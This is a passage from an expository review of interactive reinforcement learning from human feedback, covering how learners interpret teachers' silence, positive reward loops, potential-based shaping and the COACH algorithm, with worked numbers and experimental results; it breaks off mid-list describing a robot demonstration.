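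| The teacher is bored with the behaviour | Less praise, perhaps criticism | Feedback, perhaps praise for the novelty | Praise stays low |

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to record each response, the action that prompted it, and whether the teacher was watching. It would also help to set the agent's behaviour in advance, so that half the teachers see an agent that masters the task and half see one that performs poorly for just as long. If praise for right actions declined equally in both groups, the cause would be time spent teaching. If it declined only with the improving agent, the cause would be the agent's progress. Making that agent suddenly relapse near the end would then show whether the silent teachers were still paying attention. The misbehaving Tetris agents came close to this test, but they made deliberate mistakes throughout training, so their teachers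 never saw a settled period of good play with which to compare the mistakes.

### Teachers who praise, criticise, do both or do neither

Silence can also carry information when a teacher's habits don't change. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and nothing for bad, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did something wrong. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) studied how common such habits are among people who train software.

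The teachers trained a cartoon dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The teacher could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The researchers then calculated how often each teacher had responded to right moves and to wrong moves, and they counted a rate above one half as responding and a rate below it as staying silent.

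| Strategy | Usual response to a right move | Usual response to a wrong move | Volunteers' sessions | Paid online workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

These are counts of training sessions, and many people trained more than one dog. The volunteers' sessions came from 105 people. Some volunteers belonged to online dog-training groups, which helps explain why they relied so much on rewards. In one of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers earned a bonus if the dog reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. Some workers trained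 a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but this had no significant effect on their strategies.

### The likelihood of silence

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), turned these habits into a model with three numbers. The error rate, ε, is the chance that the teacher misjudges an action. The other two are the chance of silence after an action the teacher considers right, μ₊, and after one the teacher considers wrong, μ₋. The probability of each response then depends on whether the action was really right:

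| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

A reward-focused teacher with an error rate of 0.05 might be silent after 10% of the actions she considers right and 90% of those she considers wrong. She would then be silent after a right action with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.14, and after a wrong one with probability 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86. Her silence is therefore evidence that the action was wrong, since it is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one.

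Praise is 19 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one, and criticism is 19 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. Both ratios depend only on the error rate. The teacher's strategy affects only the meaning of silence. If she were equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions, the learner could infer nothing from her silence.

The first algorithm built on this model is SABL, short for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. For each situation, it starts by giving every action an equal probability of being right, and it always tries the most probable one. After each response, it multiplies each action's probability by the chance that the teacher would respond that way if that action were right, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With four possible moves, each starts at 25%. If the dog runs left and the teacher in the illustration stays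 silent, the probability of "left" falls to 5%. Her silence is almost as useful as explicit criticism, which would have lowered it to 2%.

SABL has to be given the two silence rates in advance. I-SABL, the "inferring" version, estimates them during training. Explicit feedback soon reveals the right action in some situations, and the algorithm can check how often the teacher was silent after right and wrong actions there. In practice it alternates between two calculations until the answer stops changing. It weighs every possible pair of silence rates by how well they explain the session so far, given its current guess at the right actions. It then updates that guess, using the score

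α × (praises − criticisms) + β × silences

for each action in each situation. The number α is positive and the same for all actions. The number β comes from the estimated silence rates, and is negative if silence tends to follow mistakes and positive if it tends to follow success.

### How much the silence was worth

In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two learners that averaged numerical feedback. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. SABL learned the right response to all twelve rat positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the others, and it needed significantly fewer actions when it succeeded. But this version of SABL assumed a balanced teacher and so ignored silence too, which means its advantage must have come from something else, such as using only the teacher's last signal after each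 action, which let people correct a wrong key press.

The second volunteer study most directly tested the value of reading silence, because it compared this version of SABL with I-SABL. About three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, which made silence informative. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, and needed significantly fewer actions to do so. The two learned the first half and the first three-quarters of the responses about equally fast, which makes sense because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can work out what the teacher's silence means. I-SABL's advantage would probably have been much smaller with teachers like the paid workers, who mostly responded to everything.

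The researchers also used simulated teachers in a larger task, in which the learner had to work out which of 192 possible policies the teacher had in mind. The teachers misjudged 5% of actions. Depending on their strategy, they were silent after 10% or 90% of right and wrong actions. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the policy.

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
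|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

Learners that ignored silence took more than twice as long to learn from a reward-focused or punishment-focused teacher. Misreading silence was worse than ignoring it, because the learner took silence after its mistakes as approval, or silence after its successes as criticism. Interpreting silence correctly greatly reduced the teacher's effort. I-SABL needed an average of only 15 explicit signals from the punishment-focused teacher, who gave less feedback as the learner improved.

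### When the meaning of silence changes

All of these calculations depend on the teacher's silence rates staying the same, and fading changes them. Suppose the teacher decides that the dog has learned its job. She stops rewarding most right actions and starts punishing mistakes, so she is now silent after 90% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones. Her silence now favours "right" by about 6 to 1, but a learner that still uses the old rates counts it as 6 to 1 for "wrong".

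Suppose this learner has received three rewards for the right move in a situation. It now rates that move 19 × 19 × 19, or 6,859, times as likely to be right as any one alternative. Each silence divides this figure by about 6, so after five silences in a row the learner abandons the right move. If the teacher punishes all three wrong moves as the learner tries them, it returns to the right one, but it abandons that move again after only two more silences. The teacher is silent because she approves, yet her silence repeatedly leads the learner to make mistakes. A learner that ignored silence would have kept the right move throughout.

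I-SABL can revise its estimates, but it fits one rate of silence after right actions and one after wrong actions to the whole session. In a hypothetical session, the learner gets 40 of its first 100 actions right and, after the teacher's habit changes, 90 of the next 100. Over the whole session, the teacher is silent after 65% of right actions and 79% of wrong ones. Even if I-SABL had the correct label for every action, these pooled rates would make silence weak evidence of a mistake, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1, although silence after the change is strong evidence of success.

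A complete reversal like this seems rare. Loftin and colleagues split each volunteer session at its midpoint and classified each half. Only one session in 227 went from reward-focused to punishment-focused. In the first study, 85% of sessions kept the same strategy throughout, and the most common change, in 7%, was from reward-focused to balanced. These teachers had begun to punish mistakes they used to ignore, perhaps to protect a skill the dog had already learned. But the sessions averaged no more than about four minutes, so people had little time to phase out their praise. Classifying teachers by a cutoff of one half also misses smaller changes, such as a teacher whose silence after right moves rises from 5% to 45%.

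Some volunteers described such changes themselves. One rewarded every right move at first and ignored wrong ones, then switched to rewarding right moves at random as the dog became "better and better". If this person eventually rewarded half of the right moves, silence would still point towards "wrong", but by less than 2 to 1. Another allowed mistakes at the beginning because the dog was "new" to the task, and punished them once it had "learned" what to do. Both said they changed their feedback because the dog had improved, which is better evidence of deliberate fading than a falling count of signals. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending their model to follow such changes during a session, but did not build or test that version.

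## Praise for steps in the right direction, and the loops it can create

Even a teacher who responds to every action and never changes her standard can mislead a learner. Suppose she praises a robot for each step towards a goal and scolds it mildly for each step away. If the robot tries to collect as much reward as possible, it may get more by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal.

Say that a step towards the goal earns 1, a step away earns −0.5, reaching the goal ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot stands one step from the goal and has these choices:

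| What the robot does | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Finishes at once | 1 |
| Steps back, steps forward, then finishes | −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.21 |
| Steps back and forward forever | (−0.5 + 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1 |

In the last row, each two-step round is worth 0.4, and each new round counts for 0.81 times as much as the one before. The robot therefore never finishes, because finishing would end the praise.

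Small changes to the numbers would make finishing the better choice. The teacher could punish a step back by more than 0.71, or reward the last step with more than 2.1. The designer could also set the discount factor below about 0.82 (Sophie's was 0.75), so that distant rounds are worth too little to make looping the better choice.

Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle, or a positive circuit. It first became known as a mistake made by engineers. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

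### Twenty-four dogs and a garden

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether ordinary people's feedback contains such loops. They showed 39 online workers a three-by-three yard of tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and a garden covered the other four tiles. The workers had to teach dogs to walk from the bottom left corner to the house without entering the garden, which takes two moves up and then two to the right.

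Each worker saw 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move. After each move, the worker chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1). Because every dog was new, workers could not judge a move against the dog's earlier behaviour.

The researchers then added up the feedback for a loop of six moves. The dog goes up twice and right once along the path, down through two garden tiles, and left onto its starting tile. A teacher who praises every correct move and scolds every wrong one would give +0.5 four times, since leaving the garden is correct, and −0.5 twice, for a total of +1 per loop. The workers' actual feedback averaged +1.20 per loop, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 workers.

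Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) report in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that 35 of the same 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Most of these teachers therefore don't seem to have thought that the scolding would outweigh the praise and make the loop unattractive. The type of feedback also made little difference. In a new experiment, 40 people used only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and 40 used only words. Counting several possible loops, 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group produced at least one that they expected a dog to find rewarding.

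About 15 of the original 39 teachers rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any move onto a path tile, even one that took the dog away from the house, so a dog could earn praise in both directions. Only five of these 16 had left out the house when describing the task beforehand, so misunderstanding explains few of their choices. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson. That would be a form of scaffolding, but the experiment used single moves by unrelated dogs, so it cannot show whether a second lesson would have followed.

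### What learners did with the praise

The 2019 paper also tested learners that changed their behaviour in response to people's feedback. In three experiments, each with 180 people, the learner had ten game days to master the same route, with at most ten moves a day. The learner was a dog in two of the experiments and a four-year-old boy called Alex in the third, where he had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

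Each person taught one of six algorithms. Four maximised total reward. The other two treated feedback as a message about which action was right, much as the algorithms of Loftin and colleagues do. One of these two began with 2,592 possible policies, all equally probable. After feedback of size f, it multiplied the odds that the action was right by e to the power 2f. Praise (0.5) multiplied the odds by 2.7, a treat (1) multiplied them by 7.4, a scolding (−0.5) divided them by 2.7, and a response of 0 left them unchanged. This algorithm doesn't add up future praise, so it gains nothing by walking in a loop.

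People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they reliably taught the whole task only to the two that treated feedback as a message. The others went back and forth collecting praise instead of going in to finish the task. Those that planned ahead with a map of the yard were harder to teach than those that learned by trial and error, presumably because they were better at finding these loops.

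When Ho and colleagues replaced the people with simulated teachers who rewarded only reaching the goal and punished wrong moves, all six algorithms learned the task, so it was not too hard for the reward maximisers. When the simulated teachers also rewarded each right step, mainly the two message-readers learned it. This comparison shows that the content of the feedback matters, but it does not test scaffolding, because neither kind of simulated teacher changed its rules.

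Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same problem in a different task. People taught a simulated robot to cross a maze-like grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. TAMER's model of the person's feedback supplied the rewards, and the robot planned its moves to maximise them. The discount factor was 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. At 0, the robot considered only the feedback for its next move.

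The more far-sighted the robot was, the less often it reached the goal. At each discount factor, every robot that never reached it had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than every robot that did. Of the 42 models of people's feedback, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total. Without discounting, all 35 would keep a robot from the goal. With discounting, a loop can have a positive total and still be worth less than finishing. Half of the teachers who gave mostly criticism also created a positive loop, so these loops were not limited to people with the bias towards praise seen among Sophie's players.

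One remedy is to keep the learner short-sighted, as TAMER does, but then the teacher has to judge every step, and the learner finds out little about the goal itself. Knox and Stone tried another remedy, sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal and having it count the praise it would receive on the next trip. In the example that opens this section, a robot that could start again after finishing would earn 1 on every step, for a total of 10, far more than the 2.1 from pacing.

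With this change, far-sighted robots learned about as well as short-sighted ones, as long as there was some discounting. When the researchers blocked the best path after training, 9 of the 19 successful robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way to the goal, while none with a factor of 0 or 0.7 did. But the change worked much less well when the robot could update its plans only for squares near its current position, as robots in larger tasks usually must.

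### Rewards that cannot make a loop pay

Designers have a more general solution, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which rises as the learner gets closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the reward for the task itself. This is potential-based shaping.

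In the example, let the goal have a potential of 0, the square next to it −1, and the square before that −2. With γ = 0.9, stepping from the −2 square to the −1 square earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2, or 1.1. Stepping back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1, or −0.8. The final step to the goal earns 1.

If the robot finishes at once, it collects 1 in extra rewards. If it paces forever, the first round is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.19, and all the rounds together are worth 0.19 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), which is also 1. The totals match because the robot gains a square's potential on entering and loses it on leaving, so only the potential of its starting square remains, whatever it does next. The extra rewards can guide early learning, but only the reward for the task determines whether finishing is better than pacing. If the designer adds 1 for reaching the goal, finishing is worth 2 and pacing is still worth 1.

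*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. The exception is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.

An untrained teacher is unlikely to give feedback of this kind. Ignoring discounting, she would have to punish every step back as strongly as she rewards the same step forward. Many of the dog trainers praised steps in both directions along the path. Even someone who judged every move correctly would need very uneven amounts of praise and punishment. If she praised the four right moves in the garden loop at 0.5 each, she would have to give the dog an electric shock for each of the other two moves to bring the total to zero. And if her feedback is the robot's only reward, even perfect potential-based feedback would give it no reason to finish,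 so she would have to add a separate reward for arriving. Rewarding only arrival is simpler, but then the learner gets no praise before its first success.

### Incentive or message

Ho and colleagues see the loops as evidence about what people mean by praise. Teachers might intend feedback as a reward for the learner to maximise, or as a message about which behaviour is right. A teacher who thought of praise as an incentive should avoid loops, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them. If praise is a message, a loop does no harm, because "that was right" stays true however often the learner hears it.

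Nearly everyone created loops, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that people mean their feedback as messages rather than incentives. Randløv and Alstrøm certainly meant their rewards as incentives, and they still created a loop by accident. Whatever people intend, they are bad at foreseeing what a reward-maximising learner will do.

The teachers' behaviour after the loops appeared is more informative. People who taught reward-maximising learners could watch them walk back and forth, and the teachers' bonus supposedly depended on how well the learner did at the end. Yet they reduced their praise for steps along the path no more than teachers of the other learners did. In one experiment, they gave slightly more praise to learners that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. This fits the message reading well, although ten short days may not have been long enough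 for them to work out what was going wrong.

Some teachers in the maze study did try to adapt. One who taught a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and that only punishment worked. In general, teachers of more far-sighted robots gave less praise relative to criticism. Those robots also made more mistakes, so a teacher with a fixed standard would criticise them more, and the result doesn't contradict the dog experiments. The dog experiments avoid this ambiguity by comparing responses to the same right steps.

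Research on people punishing other people also supports the reading of feedback as a message. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that takes nothing from the offender but communicates disapproval to work as well as one that imposes a loss. In some situations, people preferred the punishment without a loss. These results concern what people expect of punishment. A standard reinforcement learner would not respond to a punishment worth zero.

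Both readings can also be partly true. Ho and colleagues point out that praise and punishment probably work as signs of right and wrong only because one is pleasant and the other isn't. The simplest form of the message reading, in which teachers reward right moves and punish wrong ones, doesn't describe the 16 people who praised any step along the path. It also leaves out a change that appeared when people taught the same dog for longer.

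### Whether fading closes the loop in time

In two further experiments, each teacher trained a single dog. The dog's moves followed a script, although the teachers believed that it was learning from them. It improved over several game days, walked the route perfectly for a while, and then made the six moves of the garden loop. The first experiment, with 37 people, appeared in the 2015 paper, and the second, with 41, was new in 2019. Together with the single-move experiment, they show how people responded to the same six moves after different histories:

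| What the teacher had seen before | Average total for the loop |
|---|---|
| A new dog for every move | +1.20 |
| One dog that improved, then had two perfect days | +0.67 |
| One dog that improved, then had seven perfect days | +0.19 |

The last total could be zero, given the spread of responses. In both experiments, praise for the right steps along the path fell from day to day, by about 0.03 a day in the shorter one and 0.05 in the longer one. But after seven perfect days, the dog still received about 0.43 for a right step. The teachers' daily ratings of the dog's ability also followed its true ability closely, with an average correlation of more than 0.9.

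This looks like fading, and Ho and colleagues describe some teachers as trying to "wean" the dog off rewards. It is also close to a test of whether teachers use a relative standard, because the actions stay the same while the history varies. But the researchers did not assign people at random to the three experiments. The teachers who saw more perfect days had also been teaching for longer, so boredom could have produced the same decline.

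In the first experiment with real learners, the dog made a random move 20% of the time, and praise for right steps fell by about 0.009 a day. In the second, the dog always followed its current policy, and praise fell by about 0.027 a day, three times as fast. Both experiments lasted ten days, so time alone doesn't easily explain the difference. People may have reduced their praise sooner for a dog that behaved consistently. This is only suggestive, because the two groups were separate and Ho and colleagues did not test the difference between them.

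Fading praise can, in principle, remove a loop. If the teacher in the opening example keeps the penalty for a step back at 0.5 but gradually lowers the reward for every step forward, including the last, finishing becomes worth more than pacing once that reward drops below about 0.70. At 0.05 a day, this would take six days, and a reward-maximising robot could learn to pace long before then. If the teacher's criticism fades in the same proportion as her praise, the loop remains, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

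Unlike a real maximiser, the scripted dog completed the task whatever feedback it received, so its teachers could reduce their praise after watching it succeed day after day. The teacher of a learner caught in a loop never sees that success, and so never has that reason to stop praising the steps along the way. When people taught real maximisers for ten days, their praise declined a little, but not enough to stop the loops.

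The decline in praise matters much less for a learner that treats feedback as evidence of whether an action is right. Praise of 0.9 multiplies the odds that the action is right by 6, and praise of 0.4 still multiplies them by 2.2. Any praise, however faint, makes the learner more confident, so it would start to doubt a correct step only if the teacher began to punish it. None of these experiments compared faded praise with constant praise for the same learner, so they don't show whether fading helps either kind of learner.

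They do reveal a gap in the simple message model, because a step that is right on the second day is still right on the twelfth. Ho and colleagues suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows to the model. If praise means "better than you usually do", it should decrease as the learner improves, even when the teacher is not tired or bored.

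## Training a virtual dog: praise that depends on what the learner did before

MacGlashan and colleagues used a cartoon dog in a yard of coloured tiles to test whether praise means "better than you usually do". They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on the green ones.

The dog could behave in three ways. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles to the goal. An "alright" dog went left, then up, then to the goal, which avoided the green tiles but took longer than necessary. A "good" dog took the shortest route around the green tiles. Participants watched an example of each before they started, and the researchers told them that earlier training had already made their own dog bad, alright or good at the task.

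After each step, participants moved a slider that started at "do nothing". Its labels ranged from a mild electric shock through scolding and praise to treats, and the researchers converted its position to a number from −50 to 50. Everyone watched three walks from the same starting tile, and the dog followed a script regardless of their feedback. On the first two walks, it behaved badly in one group, alright in another and well in the third. On the third walk, every dog took the alright route, so all three groups saw the same first move from the same tile. The groups differed only in what people had already seen and heard about the dog.

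| First two walks | Third walk | Mean score for its first step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright, an improvement | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Alright, no change | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Alright, a decline | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The first group's scores were significantly higher than those of the other two groups, by 28 and 21 points, which is about as large as the spread within a group. The other two did not differ significantly from each other. Judging by the test results, each group probably had only 15 to 20 people. Not everyone in the first group rewarded progress. Half gave the step about 24 or more, but the group's mean was 9.8, so the other half must have averaged below zero.

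This is much better evidence that teachers use a relative standard than a falling count of signals is. All three groups had been teaching for the same number of walks, so tiredness cannot explain the difference between them. Novelty cannot explain it either, because the first and third groups both saw their dog change its route on the third walk, yet one group praised the first step and the other criticised it.

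The study doesn't rule out that people who have just watched two bad walks are kind to any milder one, whichever dog does it. The researchers could have checked this by using a new dog for the third walk. The labels may also have affected the feedback, since someone who hears that a dog is "bad" may expect less of it before it moves. That would still be a relative standard, but one based on the dog's reputation as well as its behaviour. The paper also doesn't state that participants were assigned to groups at random.

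### Three strategies from animal training

Professional animal trainers deliberately change their feedback as the animal learns. MacGlashan and colleagues took three such strategies from behaviour analysis, the field that studies how rewards and punishments change behaviour, and explained in an earlier version of the paper why each could help a learner.

Their first strategy, which they call "diminishing returns", is to gradually reduce praise. This saves effort and means nobody has to declare training over and switch the robot to a separate working mode.

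In the second, "differential feedback", the trainer grades each response by how much the behaviour has improved or worsened. A big reward highlights the most important changes.

In the third, "policy shaping", the trainer rewards an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punishes it once the learner can do better. The woman with the cleaning robot did this when she praised the detour and later criticised it. Policy shaping always gives the learner a direction for improvement, even when there are far too many possible policies to search.

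The dog experiment tests only policy shaping, and does so indirectly. Each person scored the critical step after just one kind of history, so nobody in the study praised a route and later punished it. Instead, one group rewarded the imperfect route and two other groups punished it.

### One formula for all three

MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the advantage, produces all three strategies at once. Its definition is

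A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. (The table in Q-learning instead estimates the reward if the learner acts as well as it can afterwards.) V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by how often the current policy chooses each one. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than the learner's average in that state.

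In this example, a state has three actions worth 0, 5 and 10. The learner already behaves well everywhere else, so only its choice in this state changes and the three values stay constant.

| The learner nearly always picks | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| The middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
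| The best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A teacher who follows the formula shows policy shaping by giving the middle action, which is always worth 5, feedback of +5 when the learner favours the worst action and −5 when it favours the best. The teacher also gives differential feedback, so a learner that usually picks the worst action gets +5 for a modest improvement and +10 for a large one. Praise for the best action has diminishing returns, falling from +10 to 0 as the learner adopts it.

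The advantages change gradually as the learner improves. If the learner picks the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, V is 10p. The best action's advantage is then 10(1 − p), and the middle action's is 5 − 10p, which turns negative once the learner picks the best action more than half the time. When the learner has mastered the whole task, no action has a positive advantage, so a teacher who followed the formula exactly would respond only to mistakes.

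A teacher has to estimate the learner's policy from its behaviour. The formula for the advantage uses only the current policy, regardless of how the learner acquired it, although the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the advantage's sign as depending on how the current policy compares with earlier ones. In the dog experiment, both accounts predict the same feedback, because the first two walks were both the dog's past and the best clue to what it would do next. The predictions would differ if the researchers told people that someone had wiped the dog's memory before the third walk, because the dog's past would be the same but would no longer reveal anything about its current policy.

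### Where the dog trainers depart from the formula

The advantage correctly predicts praise for the dog that improved and criticism for the dog that got worse, but it fails for the dog that took the alright route every time. An action the learner always takes has an advantage of zero, yet the group training this dog gave an average score of −18.3. The advantage also predicts the harshest scores for the dog that got worse, but that dog did not receive them.

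One possible reason is that the scripted dog ignored its teachers. If people had already criticised the detour on the first two walks, they saw on the third that the dog had learned nothing from this, and they may have pushed the slider further down out of annoyance or in the hope that a stronger signal would work. Their scores from the earlier walks would help to test this, but MacGlashan and colleagues report only those from the critical step.

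People may also have used two standards at once, giving credit for any improvement and otherwise comparing the dog with the best route. They had been told to make the dog walk as fast as possible and had seen the shortest route in the examples. If so, the middle action in the worked state would score +5 for the improving learner and −5 for the other two, which matches the pattern of significant differences.

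Praise also seems to fade more slowly than the formula predicts. In the longer single-dog experiment by Ho and colleagues, people still praised correct steps after seven perfect days, although the advantage of those steps should have been close to zero by then. So there is good evidence that people's feedback depends on the learner's policy, but much weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

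### COACH: the teacher as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and named it Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor is the policy, which depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. The critic learns to estimate V and, after each move, calculates how much better or worse things went than expected:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

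If the critic's estimates are right, this error equals the advantage on average. The actor uses it to decide whether to make the last action more or less likely. COACH removes the critic and puts the teacher's feedback, f, in its place:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Praise moves θ in this direction, criticism moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Common actions get more updates because the learner takes them more often, and the division compensates for this.

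For example, a learner might choose among three equally likely actions, each with a preference number. An action's probability is proportional to e raised to its preference. With a learning rate of 0.3, a single +1 raises the chosen action's probability from 33% to 40%, and a single −1 lowers it to 27%.

COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the teacher's feedback for each action averages

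Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that is the same for all actions in that state. Setting it to V(s) gives the advantage. The choice makes no difference on average because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. If the teacher adds v to every score, the average effect on the update is the sum of π(s, a) × v × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a) over all actions. This simplifies to v times the change in the total probability, which is zero.

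This freedom means COACH can work with more kinds of feedback than its motivation suggests. A teacher who always compares the dog's action with the best one would give −10, −5 and 0 in the worked state, whatever the learner usually does. This fixed standard still satisfies the condition, with v(s) = 10. Only the gaps between scores for different actions in the same state have to be right. A teacher who mixes two standards can get those gaps wrong. If the learner favours the worst action, the mixed rule above gives −10, +5 and +10, so the gaps are 15 and 5 instead of 5 and 5. The order is still correct, but the convergence proof no longer applies.

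COACH also keeps a mastered skill after the teacher stops praising it, because it doesn't update its behavior without feedback. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. He keeps writing them after graduation, when the mentor no longer reads his work. A learner that treated the praise as a reward to collect would eventually lower the value of short sentences to neutral once the praise stopped.

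### Slow reactions and rare feedback

A robot may choose dozens of actions per second, while people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. The real-time version of COACH therefore credits each signal to the action the robot took d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of recent actions. At each step it makes two updates:

e ← λe + ∇π ÷ π, calculated for the state and action of d steps ago

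θ ← θ + α × f × e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the record fades. Feedback affects a single action when λ is 0 and a long sequence when λ is close to 1, so one "good" can then reinforce everything that led up to a success. COACH can keep several records with different values of λ, and the teacher can choose between them, for example with different buttons. If the teacher presses a button several times quickly, the algorithm adds up the presses, so people can give stronger or weaker feedback even with a simple controller.

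### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on a simulated 8-by-5 grid. The goal was worth +5, and each of the six squares on the straight line to it was worth −1. They simulated the teacher with a program that gave one of three kinds of feedback, and ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
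|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| Task rewards plus 1 for every right move | Failed, because it avoided ending the run | Slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| The exact advantage | Mostly floundered, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best of the three |

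Each algorithm did best with feedback that matched its assumptions. The last row therefore favours COACH in practice only if real teachers' feedback is close to the advantage, and the dog trainers' feedback was only partly like that. The real TAMER might also do better than that row suggests. According to the rule printed in the paper, the simulated version added each new signal to a running total, whereas the real algorithm corrects a prediction.

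Q-learning did better in a later comparison. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, ran 150 episodes on a 10-by-10 grid, also with simulated teachers. Q-learning learned good behaviour from task rewards, from right-or-wrong feedback and from the advantage. TAMER did poorly with task rewards and struggled with the advantage.

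Q-learning might sometimes cope with advantage feedback because, on average, the advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the task reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with V as the potential. As long as the policy stays fixed, such a shaping reward cannot make it worthwhile to go around in a loop. Learning changes the policy, and V with it, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of rewards that change during training, describes a theorem that partly covers this case. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential can change over time without changing which policy is best, provided that the learner loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on entering. Advantage feedback would nearly meet this condition if the policy changed slowly. However, the theorem does not guarantee that Q-learning will find the best policy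 while its feedback keeps changing.

Shah and colleagues also found a flaw in COACH itself. Its updates ignore the discount factor, γ. For example, going left might earn 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 now and nothing later. With γ = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, so the learner should go right. COACH behaves as if γ were 1, values left at 14 and goes left. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the start of the episode. They proved that E-COACH converges with all three kinds of feedback, assuming a perfectly consistent teacher. With exact advantage feedback, the original COACH should converge too.

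### A robot, a pink ball and a reward that backfired

MacGlashan and colleagues used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, for a test outside simulation. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose to move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or do nothing. A co-author of the paper trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, whose buttons sent feedback of +1, +4 or −1.

He or she taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

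- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near;
- back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far;
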